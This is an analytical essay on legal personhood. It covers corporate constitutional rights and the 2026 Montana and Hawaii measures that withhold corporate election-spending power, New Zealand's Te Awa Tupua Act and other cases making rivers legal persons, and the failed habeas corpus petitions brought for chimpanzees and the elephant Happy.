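The Fifth Amendment provides that no "person" shall be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself, or be deprived of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Companies have the right to due process but no privilege against self-incrimination, although both guarantees depend on the same word in the same sentence.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court refused corporations the privilege against self-incrimination. Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that supplied the tobacco industry, would not hand over its papers to a grand jury investigating the trade. Justice Henry Brown used the fiction account to reject the privilege, reasoning that a corporation is a creature of the state, which gives it special privileges and may therefore inspect how it has used them. In the same opinion, he used the aggregate account to hold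 that the Fourth Amendment protects companies against unreasonable searches, because a corporation is "an association of individuals under an assumed name".

The refusal has serious consequences for small businesses. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who owned and ran two companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled five to four that he had to hand them over because he held them as the companies' agent, not in his personal capacity. Prosecutors may use the records' contents but may not tell the jury that he produced them. Braswell lost his privilege because the law treats a company and its owner as different persons, the same rule that let Salomon keep £1,055.

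In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held that corporations do not have "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T had given documents to the Federal Communications Commission, which was investigating whether the company had overcharged for services to schools, and a trade association of its competitors asked to see them. The Act exempts law-enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that the exemption covered companies because the Act defines "person" to include corporations and "personal" is the adjective from "person". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that adjectives often differ in meaning from their related nouns, as "corny" has little to do with corn. He added that people use "personal" to refer to human beings, and often to distinguish private matters from a company's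 business. The Court did not rely on any of the three accounts.

### Withholding the power to spend on elections

*Citizens United* and a federal appeals court's decision the same year in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* led to super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited money. TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) describes how donors can avoid disclosure by giving to non-profits that then fund super PACs. Most opponents of *Citizens United* have wanted to overturn it or to tighten disclosure. The campaign in Montana has instead drawn on Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being and tried to change the powers a company has.

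The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* defines an "artificial person" as an entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law. The term also covers outside companies that do business or hold property in the state. An artificial person has the powers necessary or convenient for its lawful purposes, except "political spending power", which is the power to spend anything of value for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. An outside company that pays for political activity in Montana counts as doing business there. The measure exempts political committees, and it exempts genuine news and commentary unless a party, committee or candidate controls the publisher.

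Under I-194, any forbidden spending is void, and the company that made it forfeits its limited liability, its perpetual existence and its other privileges under Montana law. To recover them, it must give up an amount equal to everything it spent and certify that it will comply in future. The owners of a local hardware shop could therefore become liable for the shop's debts if it paid for an advertisement about a school levy. The penalty is weaker against a company incorporated in Delaware, because I-194 does not remove privileges granted by another state.

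Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute, worked out the legal theory. *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) reports his argument that companies are creatures of state law and that no case has required a state to give them the capacity to spend in politics. In terms of Kurki's Bundle Theory, Montana would leave companies their personhood but remove one of the things they can do with it. Justice William Rehnquist made a similar argument in his *Bellotti* dissent, which no other justice joined. Citing *Dartmouth College*, he found no reason to think that a business company needs political expression for the purposes for which a state creates it.

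Reason's *Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) objects that a similar law in Hawaii just reclassifies speech as a power that the state can revoke. Kennedy rejected a similar argument in *Citizens United*. An earlier decision had justified limits on corporate spending partly by the special advantages, such as limited liability, that states give to companies, and he answered that a state cannot require companies to give up First Amendment rights in return. I-194 looks much like that exchange, because it describes the lack of spending power as "a condition of state-conferred legal status" and enforces it by taking away limited liability. If a state can avoid the First Amendment by defining a company's powers, it could presumably also withhold the power to publish criticism of the governor, and a later legislature could withdraw the exemption for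 news.

In 2012, the Supreme Court summarily struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock*. That law prohibited spending but did not redefine companies' powers, so whether a state can prevent the spending by redefining those powers is technically still open. On existing precedent, though, the challengers probably have the better case.

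Business groups tried to stop I-194 before the vote, but Montana's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their challenge. The court considered constitutional review of a proposed initiative "disfavored" because citizens have a right to use the initiative process, according to News From The States. Voters approved the measure on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34%, with 97% of the vote counted. Opponents, including a free-market institute and the state Republican Party's central committee, sued in federal court that night, eighteen minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The party is not a corporation, as Winger (2026) points out in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, but it benefits from corporate spending.

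The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 16 November that he would not defend the measure. *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality* (O'Neil, 2026) reported that he refused because he believes it infringes free speech. Four days later, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the initiative's sponsors had asked to defend it themselves. I-194 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

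Hawaii had acted first, through its legislature. Its existing statute gave corporations "the same powers as an individual" to carry out their business. A related bill in the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) quoted this wording as the source of the problem. The new law, Act 11, removes election spending from those powers. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House with one vote against, although a deputy attorney general had reminded legislators that *Citizens United* remained the law, according to Ballotpedia. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

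Hawaii's government, unlike Montana's, has defended its law in court. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026) covers two federal suits before Judge Leslie Kobayashi, one by the Grassroot Institute, a local think tank, and the other by the US Chamber of Commerce. She heard argument in the first on 13 October and cancelled a November hearing in the second to decide it on the written briefs. As of 13 November, she had not ruled on either request to suspend the law. The state's position could still change, because the governor is replacing the attorney general. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urged state senators on 29 November to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands.

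Elsewhere the idea has made little progress. Alliance for Justice's *Corporate Power Reset Movement Updates from the States* counts about 27 bills on this model in 14 states and Congress. Good Morning America reported that almost all the state bills had failed by May 2026, including one in California that would also have put companies' limited liability at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* found organisers working in roughly two dozen more states, where about half the efforts were at the earliest stage and the rest had failed to advance before the November elections.

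## How rivers and other natural features are made into persons

Natural features can't become legal persons by registration, as companies can. Legislatures and courts have usually made them persons one at a time, and each time somebody has had to decide who represents the new person, what it owns and who pays its debts.

The best-known example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which runs 290 kilometres from Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* declares it a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. According to *Does Self-Determination Flow from the Conferral of Legal Personhood* (Kelly, 2020), no country had done this for a river before. The Act is mainly a settlement of a Māori claim against the Crown (the New Zealand state) rather than an environmental law, and most of its unusual features come from that claim.

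### The claim that the Act settled

The Whanganui iwi, or tribes, have lived along the river for nearly a thousand years and regard it as an ancestor. In 1840 fourteen of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, in which the British Crown guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their properties. The New Zealand Government's *Whanganui Iwi Whanganui River Deed of Settlement Summary* (2014) describes what followed. The Crown altered the river's rapids for a steamer service, and by 1891 most of the tribes' eel weirs were gone. In 1903 Parliament declared, without consulting the tribes, that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. From 1971 a hydroelectric scheme diverted water from the river, again without consultation.

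The tribes fought in court for the riverbed from 1938 to 1962. Several courts agreed that they had held the bed in 1840, but the Court of Appeal finally ruled that Crown titles to land along the banks had extinguished their ownership. The tribes had never thought of the bed as a separate thing that someone could own. In section 69 of the Act, the Crown acknowledges that English law forced the tribes to claim a title to the riverbed, "rather than to the River as an indivisible whole".

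In 1999 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, found that the tribes had never willingly given up the river. The Crown still would not transfer it to them. Reynecke (2022) explains in *The Braided River of Legal Personality* that Crown policy kept conservation land out of Treaty settlements. The Crown had also assured a worried public that nobody could own the water and that the tribes would not own the river. Creating a new person let both sides avoid the dispute over ownership. "The river will own itself," Christopher Finlayson, the minister who negotiated the settlement, said in the Whanganui Chronicle.

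Personhood also fit the tribes' view of the river better than a land title would have. Their spokesman, Gerrard Albert, told the Whanganui Chronicle that they had always seen the river as a single living being that includes its banks, fisheries and *mauri*, or life force. Te Aho (2014), in *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o te Awa Tupua*, describes the aim as upholding the river's *mana* (authority and standing) and its ties with its people. In the settlement deed of the same name, the parties named the new legal framework after a broad eel weir strong enough to withstand floods.

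The Act covers only the river. Parliament settled the lower-river tribes' separate land claims in September 2026, approving NZ$30 million in financial and commercial redress, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026).

### What the Act created

Section 12 recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Section 13 adds four values, including the tribes' saying "I am the River and the River is me". Section 14 then makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". That last phrase could equally apply to a company, and it does not depend on the river being alive.

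Section 15 requires officials whose decisions affect the river to "recognise and provide for" its status and values when they act under certain statutes, including those on national parks and conservation. Under others, such as the law on compulsory purchase of land, they need only have "particular regard" to them. They keep their discretion in both cases, but any written decision must explain how they complied.

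Under section 16, unless the Act expressly says otherwise, it does not limit existing private property rights in the river, affect anyone's rights to water or fish, or change how other laws apply. Section 46 also preserves public access and existing permits. The hydroelectric scheme could therefore continue diverting the headwaters, although the Crown admits in the Act that it breached the Treaty by not consulting the tribes about the scheme.

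The river acts through an office called Te Pou Tupua, its "human face". Two people hold the office together for three-year terms. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other for the Crown. Both must act in the river's interests, and neither side can dismiss an officeholder without the other's agreement. The Act gives neither officeholder a casting vote. Although the river has no shareholders, it can act through them much as a company does, which Kurki's theory requires of a person that cannot feel.

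Section 41 gave Te Awa Tupua the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned, including the gravel and sand. The river cannot sell or mortgage this land, though it can grant leases of less than 35 years. But under section 42, any part of the bed that lay in a national park, reserve or conservation area keeps that status, and the same authorities still manage it.

The Crown paid the Whanganui tribes NZ$80 million, plus $1 million towards setting up the new arrangements. The river received a $30 million fund, and anyone with a project to improve its health can apply for a grant. The Crown also promised $200,000 a year for twenty years to support Te Pou Tupua and its advisers, and $430,000 towards a strategy for the river. A group of up to 17 members writes the strategy. They represent tribes, councils, farming, tourism and other interests. Genesis Energy, which runs the hydroelectric scheme,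 appoints one of them.

### What the person consists of

The Act defines the river broadly when it describes the person, but transfers much less to it as property.

| Element | Part of the river? | Owned by Te Awa Tupua? |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | No |
| Bed that the Crown owned | Yes | Mostly, but not roads, railways or structures |
| Bed in private hands | Yes | Only if the owner agrees to transfer it |
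| Tributaries | Yes | Only the beds that the Crown owned |
| Connected lakes | Yes | No |
| Fish and wildlife | Not listed in the definition | No |
| Metaphysical elements | Yes | Not a form of property |

Reynecke concludes from this gap that the Act still divides the river into parts while calling it indivisible. That is a fair description of the property rules, but it doesn't make the river's legal personhood incoherent. A human being is a person although the law does not treat her living body as something she owns, and section 14 would work the same way if the river owned nothing. Reynecke also lists the airspace over the river among the things the Act does not transfer, but the Act's definition of "bed" includes the airspace above the water.

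Parliament did not define "metaphysical elements". The clearest illustration of the term is a statement by the Whanganui tribes in a schedule to the Act. The river has more than 240 named rapids, and the tribes hold that each is inhabited by a *kaitiaki*, a spiritual guardian responsible for the river's life force. The Crown "recognises" this statement without committing itself to the belief that the guardians exist, and no court has to rule on whether they do. A council considering a proposal to clear a rapid would have to take into account the tribes' beliefs about the rapid as well as the effect on fish, and explain how it had done so.

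The people on the river's banks are not legally part of Te Awa Tupua, although they seem to be under one of the four values, which describes it as a single entity made up of "many elements and communities". The Māori Affairs Committee, reporting on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, described the new person as separate from both the Crown and the tribes. If it were not separate, a tribe's creditors might have a claim on the riverbed.

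### Who is liable when the river floods a farm

If the river floods and ruins a farmer's crops, she can sue Te Awa Tupua by name. Te Pou Tupua must then defend the claim and take responsibility for any liability, but its two officeholders are not personally liable if they acted in good faith and within their functions.

The farmer still needs a legal ground for her claim, because the Act creates no liability for floods. Under the common law, landowners are generally liable for a natural hazard only if they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps against it. In *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), where a mound of earth slipped onto neighbouring houses, the English Court of Appeal held that what is reasonable depends partly on the owner's means. A New Zealand court that took this approach would ask what Te Pou Tupua had done about, for example, a known blockage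 in the riverbed, but it could not reasonably expect much from an office that receives $200,000 a year from the Crown.

She would probably fail if she argued instead that the floodwater is part of the person, so the person trespassed on her land. Trespass requires a voluntary act, and under section 14 only Te Pou Tupua can act for the river. The flooded field also does not become part of the river, because the Act limits the bed to land that the water covers "at its fullest flow without overtopping its banks". Even if the flood cut a permanent new channel across the farm, she would keep her title, because only Crown land passes to the river automatically.

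She may have a stronger claim against someone else. Te Awa Tupua is not liable for structures that stood on the bed when it became the owner, or for activities that the authorities had already approved. If an old weir made the flood worse, she would have to pursue its owner or the Crown, which keeps any liability it already had. If a council had neglected a flood bank, the council would be the obvious defendant.

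Someone who won a claim against Te Awa Tupua might have trouble collecting. The river cannot sell its land, and Te Pou Tupua must distribute the Crown's $30 million as grants, although it may spend the income from the fund on its own costs. When it cannot meet a liability as landowner, it must notify the tribes' trustees and two ministers, who may help but do not have to. Tax is unlikely to add to the river's debts, because Parliament exempted almost all its income from income tax and the riverbed from local property taxes. BioEdge reported that lawyers thought the river would have to pay any tax it owed but could not face a homicide charge over a drowning.

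If a farmer pollutes the river, Te Pou Tupua can go to court in the river's name. But it cannot veto a permit to discharge into the river or take water from it. Under section 46, nobody needs its consent to use the water, and the council that issues the permit decides whether Te Pou Tupua counts as an affected party.

### Hindu deities and the Ganges

Courts in India dealt with non-human persons and their guardians long before New Zealand did. When a worshipper gives land to a Hindu deity, Indian law can treat the deity, embodied in an idol, as the owner. A manager called a *shebait* looks after the property and normally sues on the deity's behalf.

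A guardian may have interests that conflict with those of the person it represents. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), relatives who took turns worshipping a family idol disagreed over whether one of them could move it to his house. The Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, held that the idol's own wishes about where it stayed mattered. It sent the case back so that the idol could have a representative with no stake in the dispute. New Zealand's Parliament dealt with the same risk by giving the river two guardians from opposing sides.

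On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in the Himalayas, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, extending the reasoning about deities to the two rivers, which Hindus consider sacred. The Te Awa Tupua Act received royal assent the same day. The court appointed three officials, including the state's chief secretary, to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers flow through other states, where its officials have no authority, and asking whether flood victims could now sue the chief secretary for damages. The court's order had no rules on such matters, unlike the New Zealand Act.

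India's Supreme Court stayed the order in July 2017, which suspended it without deciding whether it was right, though Kelly describes the order as overruled and Reynecke writes that the Court removed the rivers' status. Two years later, in its judgment on the disputed holy site at Ayodhya, the Court ruled in favour of the deity Ram as a legal person but refused to treat the site itself as one. It reasoned that making land a legal person would defeat other people's claims to own it.

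### Other statutes and rulings

New Zealand had already used personhood to settle a dispute over land. Te Urewera is a forested region that became a national park in 1954, and the Tūhoe people consider it part of their identity. Reynecke recounts that the Crown agreed to let Tūhoe own it for a trial period, but Prime Minister John Key withdrew the offer just before the signing. In 2014, the Crown and Tūhoe agreed to make Te Urewera a legal person that owns its own land.

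The board that governs Te Urewera has more power than Te Pou Tupua. It writes the management plan, issues permits and makes bylaws, which a minister must approve. It closed the area during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tūhoe appoint six of its nine members and the Crown appoints three. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 80% of the members, including at least two of the Crown's, so Tūhoe's members cannot pass a decision without the Crown's. The Crown can authorise mining without the board's permission.

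In 2025 New Zealand's Parliament made Mount Taranaki, a volcano, and its neighbouring peaks a legal person called Te Kāhui Tupua. Local tribes and the Minister of Conservation each choose half the members of the body that represents it. NEWS WIRE's *NZ Treaty of Waitangi Settlements Explorer* lists this as the third New Zealand settlement to make a natural feature a person.

Other countries have taken different routes:

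- **The Atrato, Colombia.** Communities along the river sued the government over illegal gold mining, which was poisoning the water with mercury. In 2016 the Constitutional Court declared the river a "subject of rights" and ordered the government and the communities to appoint guardians for it. The court did this without any statute on river personhood. Illegal mining continued for years afterwards.
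- **The Mar Menor, Spain.** More than 600,000 people signed a petition for a law to protect this saltwater lagoon, where farm runoff had contributed to mass deaths of fish. In 2022 Parliament made the lagoon and its basin a legal person, and the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024. Any person can sue on the lagoon's behalf, so it does not depend on a single guardian being willing to act.
- **Lake Erie, United States.** In 2014 toxic algae in the lake made tap water in Toledo, Ohio, undrinkable for about three days. Voters there approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in 2019, which gave the lake's ecosystem the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let residents sue to enforce it. A farm business challenged it the next day. In 2020 a federal judge struck it down because it was too vague for people to know what it prohibited, and he added that the city had exceeded its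 powers. Ohio had meanwhile barred lawsuits on behalf of nature, as several other states have since done.

Toledo and the Uttarakhand court each tried to govern a body of water that lies mostly outside their territory. The Whanganui runs through a single country, whose Parliament could change any conflicting law. The New Zealand law is still vague, since Te Awa Tupua's "metaphysical elements" are hardly more precise than Toledo's right to flourish. But the New Zealand wording mainly affects what officials must consider, whereas a farmer in Toledo could have faced a penalty for breaching an undefined right.

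Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights, including a right to the regeneration of its life cycles, but Reynecke treats nature there as a holder of rights and not as a legal person. Under the broadest version of the Orthodox View, any holder of a right is a person, so nature in Ecuador would be one.

### Whether the river gained any power

Critics of the Te Awa Tupua Act object more to what the Crown kept than to the idea that a river can be a person. In *The limits of legal personhood*, Simon (2026) argues that the state still makes the decisions and celebrates Māori ideas only as long as they don't threaten its authority. As further evidence, he points out that the river can be represented only through an office that the state helps to fill. Kelly measured the Act against indigenous peoples' right to self-determination and found that it did well on cultural recognition but poorly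 on self-government. *Fluid personality* criticises the continued exclusion of Māori ownership of fresh water.

These objections are largely correct about sovereignty, but no drafting of section 14 could have met them, because Simon wants Māori authority that does not depend on the Crown's permission, and any status Parliament grants requires that permission. The Whanganui tribes also accepted this compromise. Their members ratified the deed before their representatives signed it in 2014.

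Reynecke makes a more practical criticism, calling the Whanganui arrangements "instrumentally hollow" because Te Pou Tupua has almost no power to decide how people use the river. Councils can delegate some of their powers to it, but an official information request showed that no council had put it on a joint committee by the time she wrote. The tribes fill at most six of the 17 seats on the group that writes the river's strategy, and officials need only have particular regard to that strategy.

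She contrasts this with the Waikato River, which is not a legal person. Under a 2010 settlement, tribes appoint half the members of the Waikato River Authority. The authority's strategy prevails over inconsistent planning policies, and councils must amend their plans to give effect to it. *River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* (Husband, 2026) reports that in June 2026 tribes won an Environment Court case that strengthened protection of the Waikato and Waipā rivers under that strategy. A river can evidently get strong protection without personhood if its strategy binds officials, and personhood alone does not make a strategy binding.

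Reynecke accepts that the Whanganui's status has some value. The status gives the Māori view of the river a place in the law, and Te Pou Tupua can ask a court to review decisions that ignore it. An adviser quoted in the Whanganui Chronicle expected the same effect well beyond environmental law, since officials could no longer dismiss the river's status as irrelevant. But section 72 separately entitles the tribes' own trustees to be heard on matters affecting the river, which weakens the case for personhood as a way to gain access to courts and hearings.

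Ownership of the bed has had a more definite effect. Anyone who wants to build something new on or over the land that the river owns may need to deal with Te Pou Tupua. The NZ Herald reported two early cases, which Albert called the first tests of the law. In one, an electricity company, Powerco, wanted to remove power lines that crossed the river. It had to tell Te Pou Tupua how it would keep the public safe, and Te Pou Tupua had to work with the local *hapū*, or subtribes. In the other case, the district council had raised one end of a planned cycle bridge by 80 centimetres, and Te Pou Tupua took part in the review of the changed permit. Albert said the power lines took a little longer than expected but the result was positive. In both cases Te Pou Tupua was dealing with other people's plans, as a private landowner might, and neither case is evidence that the river is any cleaner.

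## Habeas corpus petitions for chimpanzees and elephants

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person by passing an Act. No American legislature has done this for an animal, so campaigners have asked judges to recognise animals as persons through habeas corpus. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which Steven Wise led for many years, filed its first petitions in late 2013 for chimpanzees in New York. It later filed others for elephants in several states. No American court has freed or moved an animal in response to one of these petitions.

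### What a petitioner has to show

A prisoner, or someone acting on the prisoner's behalf, can petition for habeas corpus even if the jailer is a private individual. If the petition raises a real question and the jailer cannot justify the detention, the judge orders the prisoner's release. Under New York law, as DiFiore summarised it in Happy's case, a petitioner must show that the detention is illegal and, generally, that winning would entitle the prisoner to immediate release.

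New York's habeas corpus statute offers the writ, or court order, to a "person illegally imprisoned or otherwise restrained in his liberty", but it doesn't define "person". According to Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, the first appeal ruling on a chimpanzee, the legislature deliberately left the word undefined. Judges had always decided case by case who could use the writ, and the legislature did not want to change that. A court therefore cannot settle the dispute by applying a statutory definition, and in theory it is free to extend the writ to a new kind of petitioner.

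The Project argued that the animals had a common-law right to bodily liberty that any cage would violate, and it did not ask for better cages. It did not accuse the owners of breaking any statute. Its lawyer told the court that the chimpanzee's owners were complying with state and federal law on keeping wild animals, and it did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo met the regulations on elephants. Whether the animal is a "person" therefore determines both whether anyone can petition for it and whether it has a right for the owner to violate.

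### The argument from autonomy

The Project argues that courts protect bodily liberty because human beings direct their own lives and suffer when others stop them. It argues that chimpanzees and elephants also direct their own lives, and that courts should protect their liberty too because like cases should be treated alike. It concludes that an animal with this right is a legal person, at least for the purpose of that right. This conclusion resembles Fasel's proposal that legal persons are holders of fundamental rights.

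Scientists supported the petitions with affidavits. Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants for over 40 years, defined autonomy as self-determined behaviour, driven by an internal cognitive process and not just by reflex. She described elephants helping injured companions to stand, wincing when another elephant reached towards a live wire, and standing guard over their dead. In 2006 Happy had become the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. The zoo's experts argued that a move might harm Happy, but they did not deny that elephants are intelligent.

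Poole's definition probably covers many more animals than the Project represents. For example, a dog that fetches its lead because it wants to go out is not acting by reflex. The Project says only that "at least some" animals should be persons, so it could require a high degree of autonomy, but then judges would need to know how high. The trial judge in Happy's case listed more than a dozen abilities that she considered sufficient, from empathy to an awareness of death, but the list does not show which of them an animal could lack and still qualify.

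### Somerset and other precedents

The Project also relies on cases in which judges used habeas corpus to free people whom the law treated as property. Its best-known example is James Somerset, an enslaved man whom Charles Steuart had bought in Virginia and brought to England. Somerset ran away, and Steuart had him seized and put on a ship to be sold in Jamaica. Three abolitionists petitioned for him, and in 1772 Lord Mansfield set him free.

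Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent in Happy's case added many more examples. In *Lemmon v People* (1860), New York's highest court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought into the state on her way from Virginia to Texas. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, had petitioned on their behalf. English judges also used the writ for wives, whose husbands had a legal power to restrain them, and for children. In 1774 Mansfield declined to give six-year-old Anne Bissell to her father, although the common law favoured him, and sent her to a school where both parents could visit.

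These cases show that a captive's status as property does not rule out habeas corpus, but they give less guidance on whether a judge can end a confinement that the law permits. Mansfield decided only that Steuart's justification was insufficient, and wrote that slavery was so odious that only "positive law", meaning enacted law, could support it. The people in *Lemmon* won partly because a New York statute freed slaves whom their owners brought into the state. In Happy's case the enacted law favoured the zoo, since New York allows private ownership of lawfully acquired wild animals and exempts accredited zoos from its ban on elephant acts. Anne Bissell's case is a better precedent for Wilson, because in it Mansfield overrode a father's legal right, but it concerned what was best for a child.

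DiFiore called the comparison with slaves "odious". Wilson knew the comparison was dangerous, and he opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, replied that neither dissenter was equating enslaved people with elephants, and that they were pointing out that the writ had been available to people whose humanity the law refused to recognise. Rivera's account of the argument is fair, but the majority can still answer that Somerset, unlike Happy, was a human being whom the law had wrongly treated as something else.

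### Tommy and the duties argument

Tommy, the chimpanzee in the 2014 appeal, lived in a cage at a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. Five appeal judges unanimously refused him the writ. Peters, who wrote the opinion, found no precedent for giving it to an animal but accepted that this did not settle the question, because the writ is flexible. She based the refusal on the view that society gives its members rights in exchange for their agreement to accept responsibilities, which she drew from social contract theory and two articles by the law professor Richard Cupp. She also quoted Salmond's and Gray's definitions of a person, which mention both rights and duties, and noted that companies bear duties too. Because a chimpanzee cannot bear duties, she held that giving it a right to liberty would be inappropriate.

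Wise, in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, called this ground unprecedented. It also seems confused. Peters cited cases on the "correlative" rights and duties of persons, but in Hohfeld's analysis the duty that correlates with a claim-right belongs to somebody else. If Tommy had a right not to live in a cage, his owner would have a duty not to keep him in one, and Tommy would not need to have any duties himself. Wilson later used Hohfeld to make the same point.

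Infants cannot bear duties either, yet English judges were using the writ to decide custody of children in the 1720s. Peters wrote in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to do so. In 2017, another New York appeal court rejected second petitions for Tommy and a chimpanzee named Kiko, reasoning that infants and comatose people are still "members of the human community". DiFiore returned to the collective argument in 2022, writing that animals, unlike "the human species", cannot be accountable individually or collectively.

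The collective answer departs from Peters's original argument, in which members of society receive rights in exchange for accepting duties. A newborn has accepted no duties, and a child with severe brain damage may never be able to. If these children have a right to liberty because other human beings can bear duties, then the right depends on their species rather than their abilities. Wilson added that social contract theory does not allow some members of a species to bind the others without their consent.

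A defender of Peters could reply that law often sorts by class to avoid judging individuals. Voting laws, for example, let a foolish adult vote but not a well-informed twelve-year-old. The reason to avoid individual tests is even stronger for liberty, because few people would want judges to decide which human beings are capable enough to deserve it. But this supports including every human being without a test, and doesn't explain why everything else should be excluded.

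The ability to bear duties also doesn't predict who can use the writ, since infants have no duties and can use it. Companies have many duties, but DiFiore pointed out that they cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a company in custody. The courts' decisions fit the simpler rule that the writ is for human beings, and the duties argument adds little to that rule.

Some replies to the argument are also poor. Wilson remarked that an estimated 70% of Americans have committed an offence that could have sent them to jail, but breaking a duty is different from being unable to have one. A court can punish a burglar because he had a duty not to steal.

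### The philosophers' brief

When Happy's case reached New York's highest court, 14 scholars, mostly philosophers, filed an *amicus* brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers*, Comstock, Donaldson and colleagues (2021) argued that the 2014 and 2017 rulings had used incompatible conceptions of "person", the first based on a social contract and the second on membership of the human species or community. The two tests can give opposite results for a comatose man, who belongs to the human community but cannot accept duties, and for a company, which can have duties but is not a human being.

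The brief discusses four conceptions and concludes that three of them, properly understood, include Happy:

- **Species.** Comstock and colleagues reject this one as arbitrary. Evolution is gradual, so no set of essential traits belongs to all human beings and to nothing else. Anyone who defends the species test by appealing to a trait such as reason is really relying on that trait, which some humans lack and some animals may have.
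- **Social contract.** For Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, the contract turned people who were already persons into citizens. Someone outside the contract is therefore not a citizen, but can still be a person.
- **Community.** Human beings brought Happy into their community and made her depend on them.
- **Capacities.** Autonomy is enough to make a being a person, though not necessary, and the trial judge had found that Happy was autonomous.

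The charge of inconsistency is correct, and DiFiore did not answer it in her opinion, which combined the duties test with the species test. But the charge is less damaging in law than in philosophy, because American courts already give "person" different meanings in different statutes, and a judge may have two independent reasons for the same result. The point about evolution is also weak in practice, because judges today can easily tell an elephant from a human being, however gradually species diverged. The objection that species is the wrong test does not depend on the point about evolution and is harder to answer.

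The community argument is too broad. If capturing an elephant and making her dependent brings her into the human community, the same is true of a dairy cow. The judges who ruled against the elephant Happy were worried about this result.

### Kiko and Judge Fahey

Kiko lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. His first appeal failed in January 2015 on a different ground from Tommy's. The judges in the New York Appellate Division's *In the Matter of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Carmen Presti* (2015) assumed for the sake of argument that Kiko was a person. They refused the writ because the Project wanted to move him to another facility, and habeas corpus is for ending a confinement, not changing its conditions.

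This rule is reasonable for a prisoner who wants a better cell, but it would defeat every petition for a captive chimpanzee or elephant, since nobody can safely release one into the street. In 2018 the state's highest court declined to hear an appeal on the two chimpanzees' second petitions. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision because the petitions largely repeated earlier ones, but he wrote that the refusal did not settle the merits. Fahey (2018), in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Patrick C. Lavery*, argued that the lower courts had misread the leading precedent on transfers, which prevented moves within a facility but allowed a move to an institution "separate and different in nature".

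He also rejected the duties argument, because anyone may seek the writ for an infant or for a parent with dementia. Without that argument, he thought, the rulings rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee is not human. He wanted courts to ask whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, rather than whether it fits the definition of a person. The answer would depend on the nature of chimpanzees as a species. He admitted struggling with whether the court was right to turn the cases away in 2015. He concluded that a chimpanzee is arguably not a person, but that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

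Fahey's question is clearer than the one about definitions, but judges must still decide where to draw the line, because a judge who considers the nature of chimpanzees will eventually have to consider the nature of pigs.

### Happy

Happy came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977 with an elephant named Grumpy. In 2002 the zoo put Grumpy down after two other elephants attacked her. A younger companion fell ill and died in 2006, and from then on Happy lived apart from other elephants, though she could touch trunks with one through a barrier. Justice Alison Tuitt, the trial judge, heard three days of argument and found that Happy was an intelligent, autonomous being "who may be entitled to liberty". But she considered herself bound by the earlier appeal rulings and "regrettably" dismissed the case.

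The state's highest court upheld the dismissal in June 2022 by five votes to two, mainly because habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human. Rivera called this reasoning circular, and it is circular as a justification. DiFiore cited *Byrn*, the abortion case in which Breitel had admitted to a similar circularity. The reasoning is perhaps enough for a court that wants only to report the existing definition, but Rivera objected that the court had the power to change the definition and had given no reason for keeping it.

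DiFiore also repeated the duties argument, and she saw the request for a transfer as an admission that Happy had no right to be at liberty. She warned that if autonomous animals had a right to liberty, their lawyers could challenge farming, medical research and the keeping of pets, and courts would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified. She asked about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, many of which live in much tighter confinement than Happy did.

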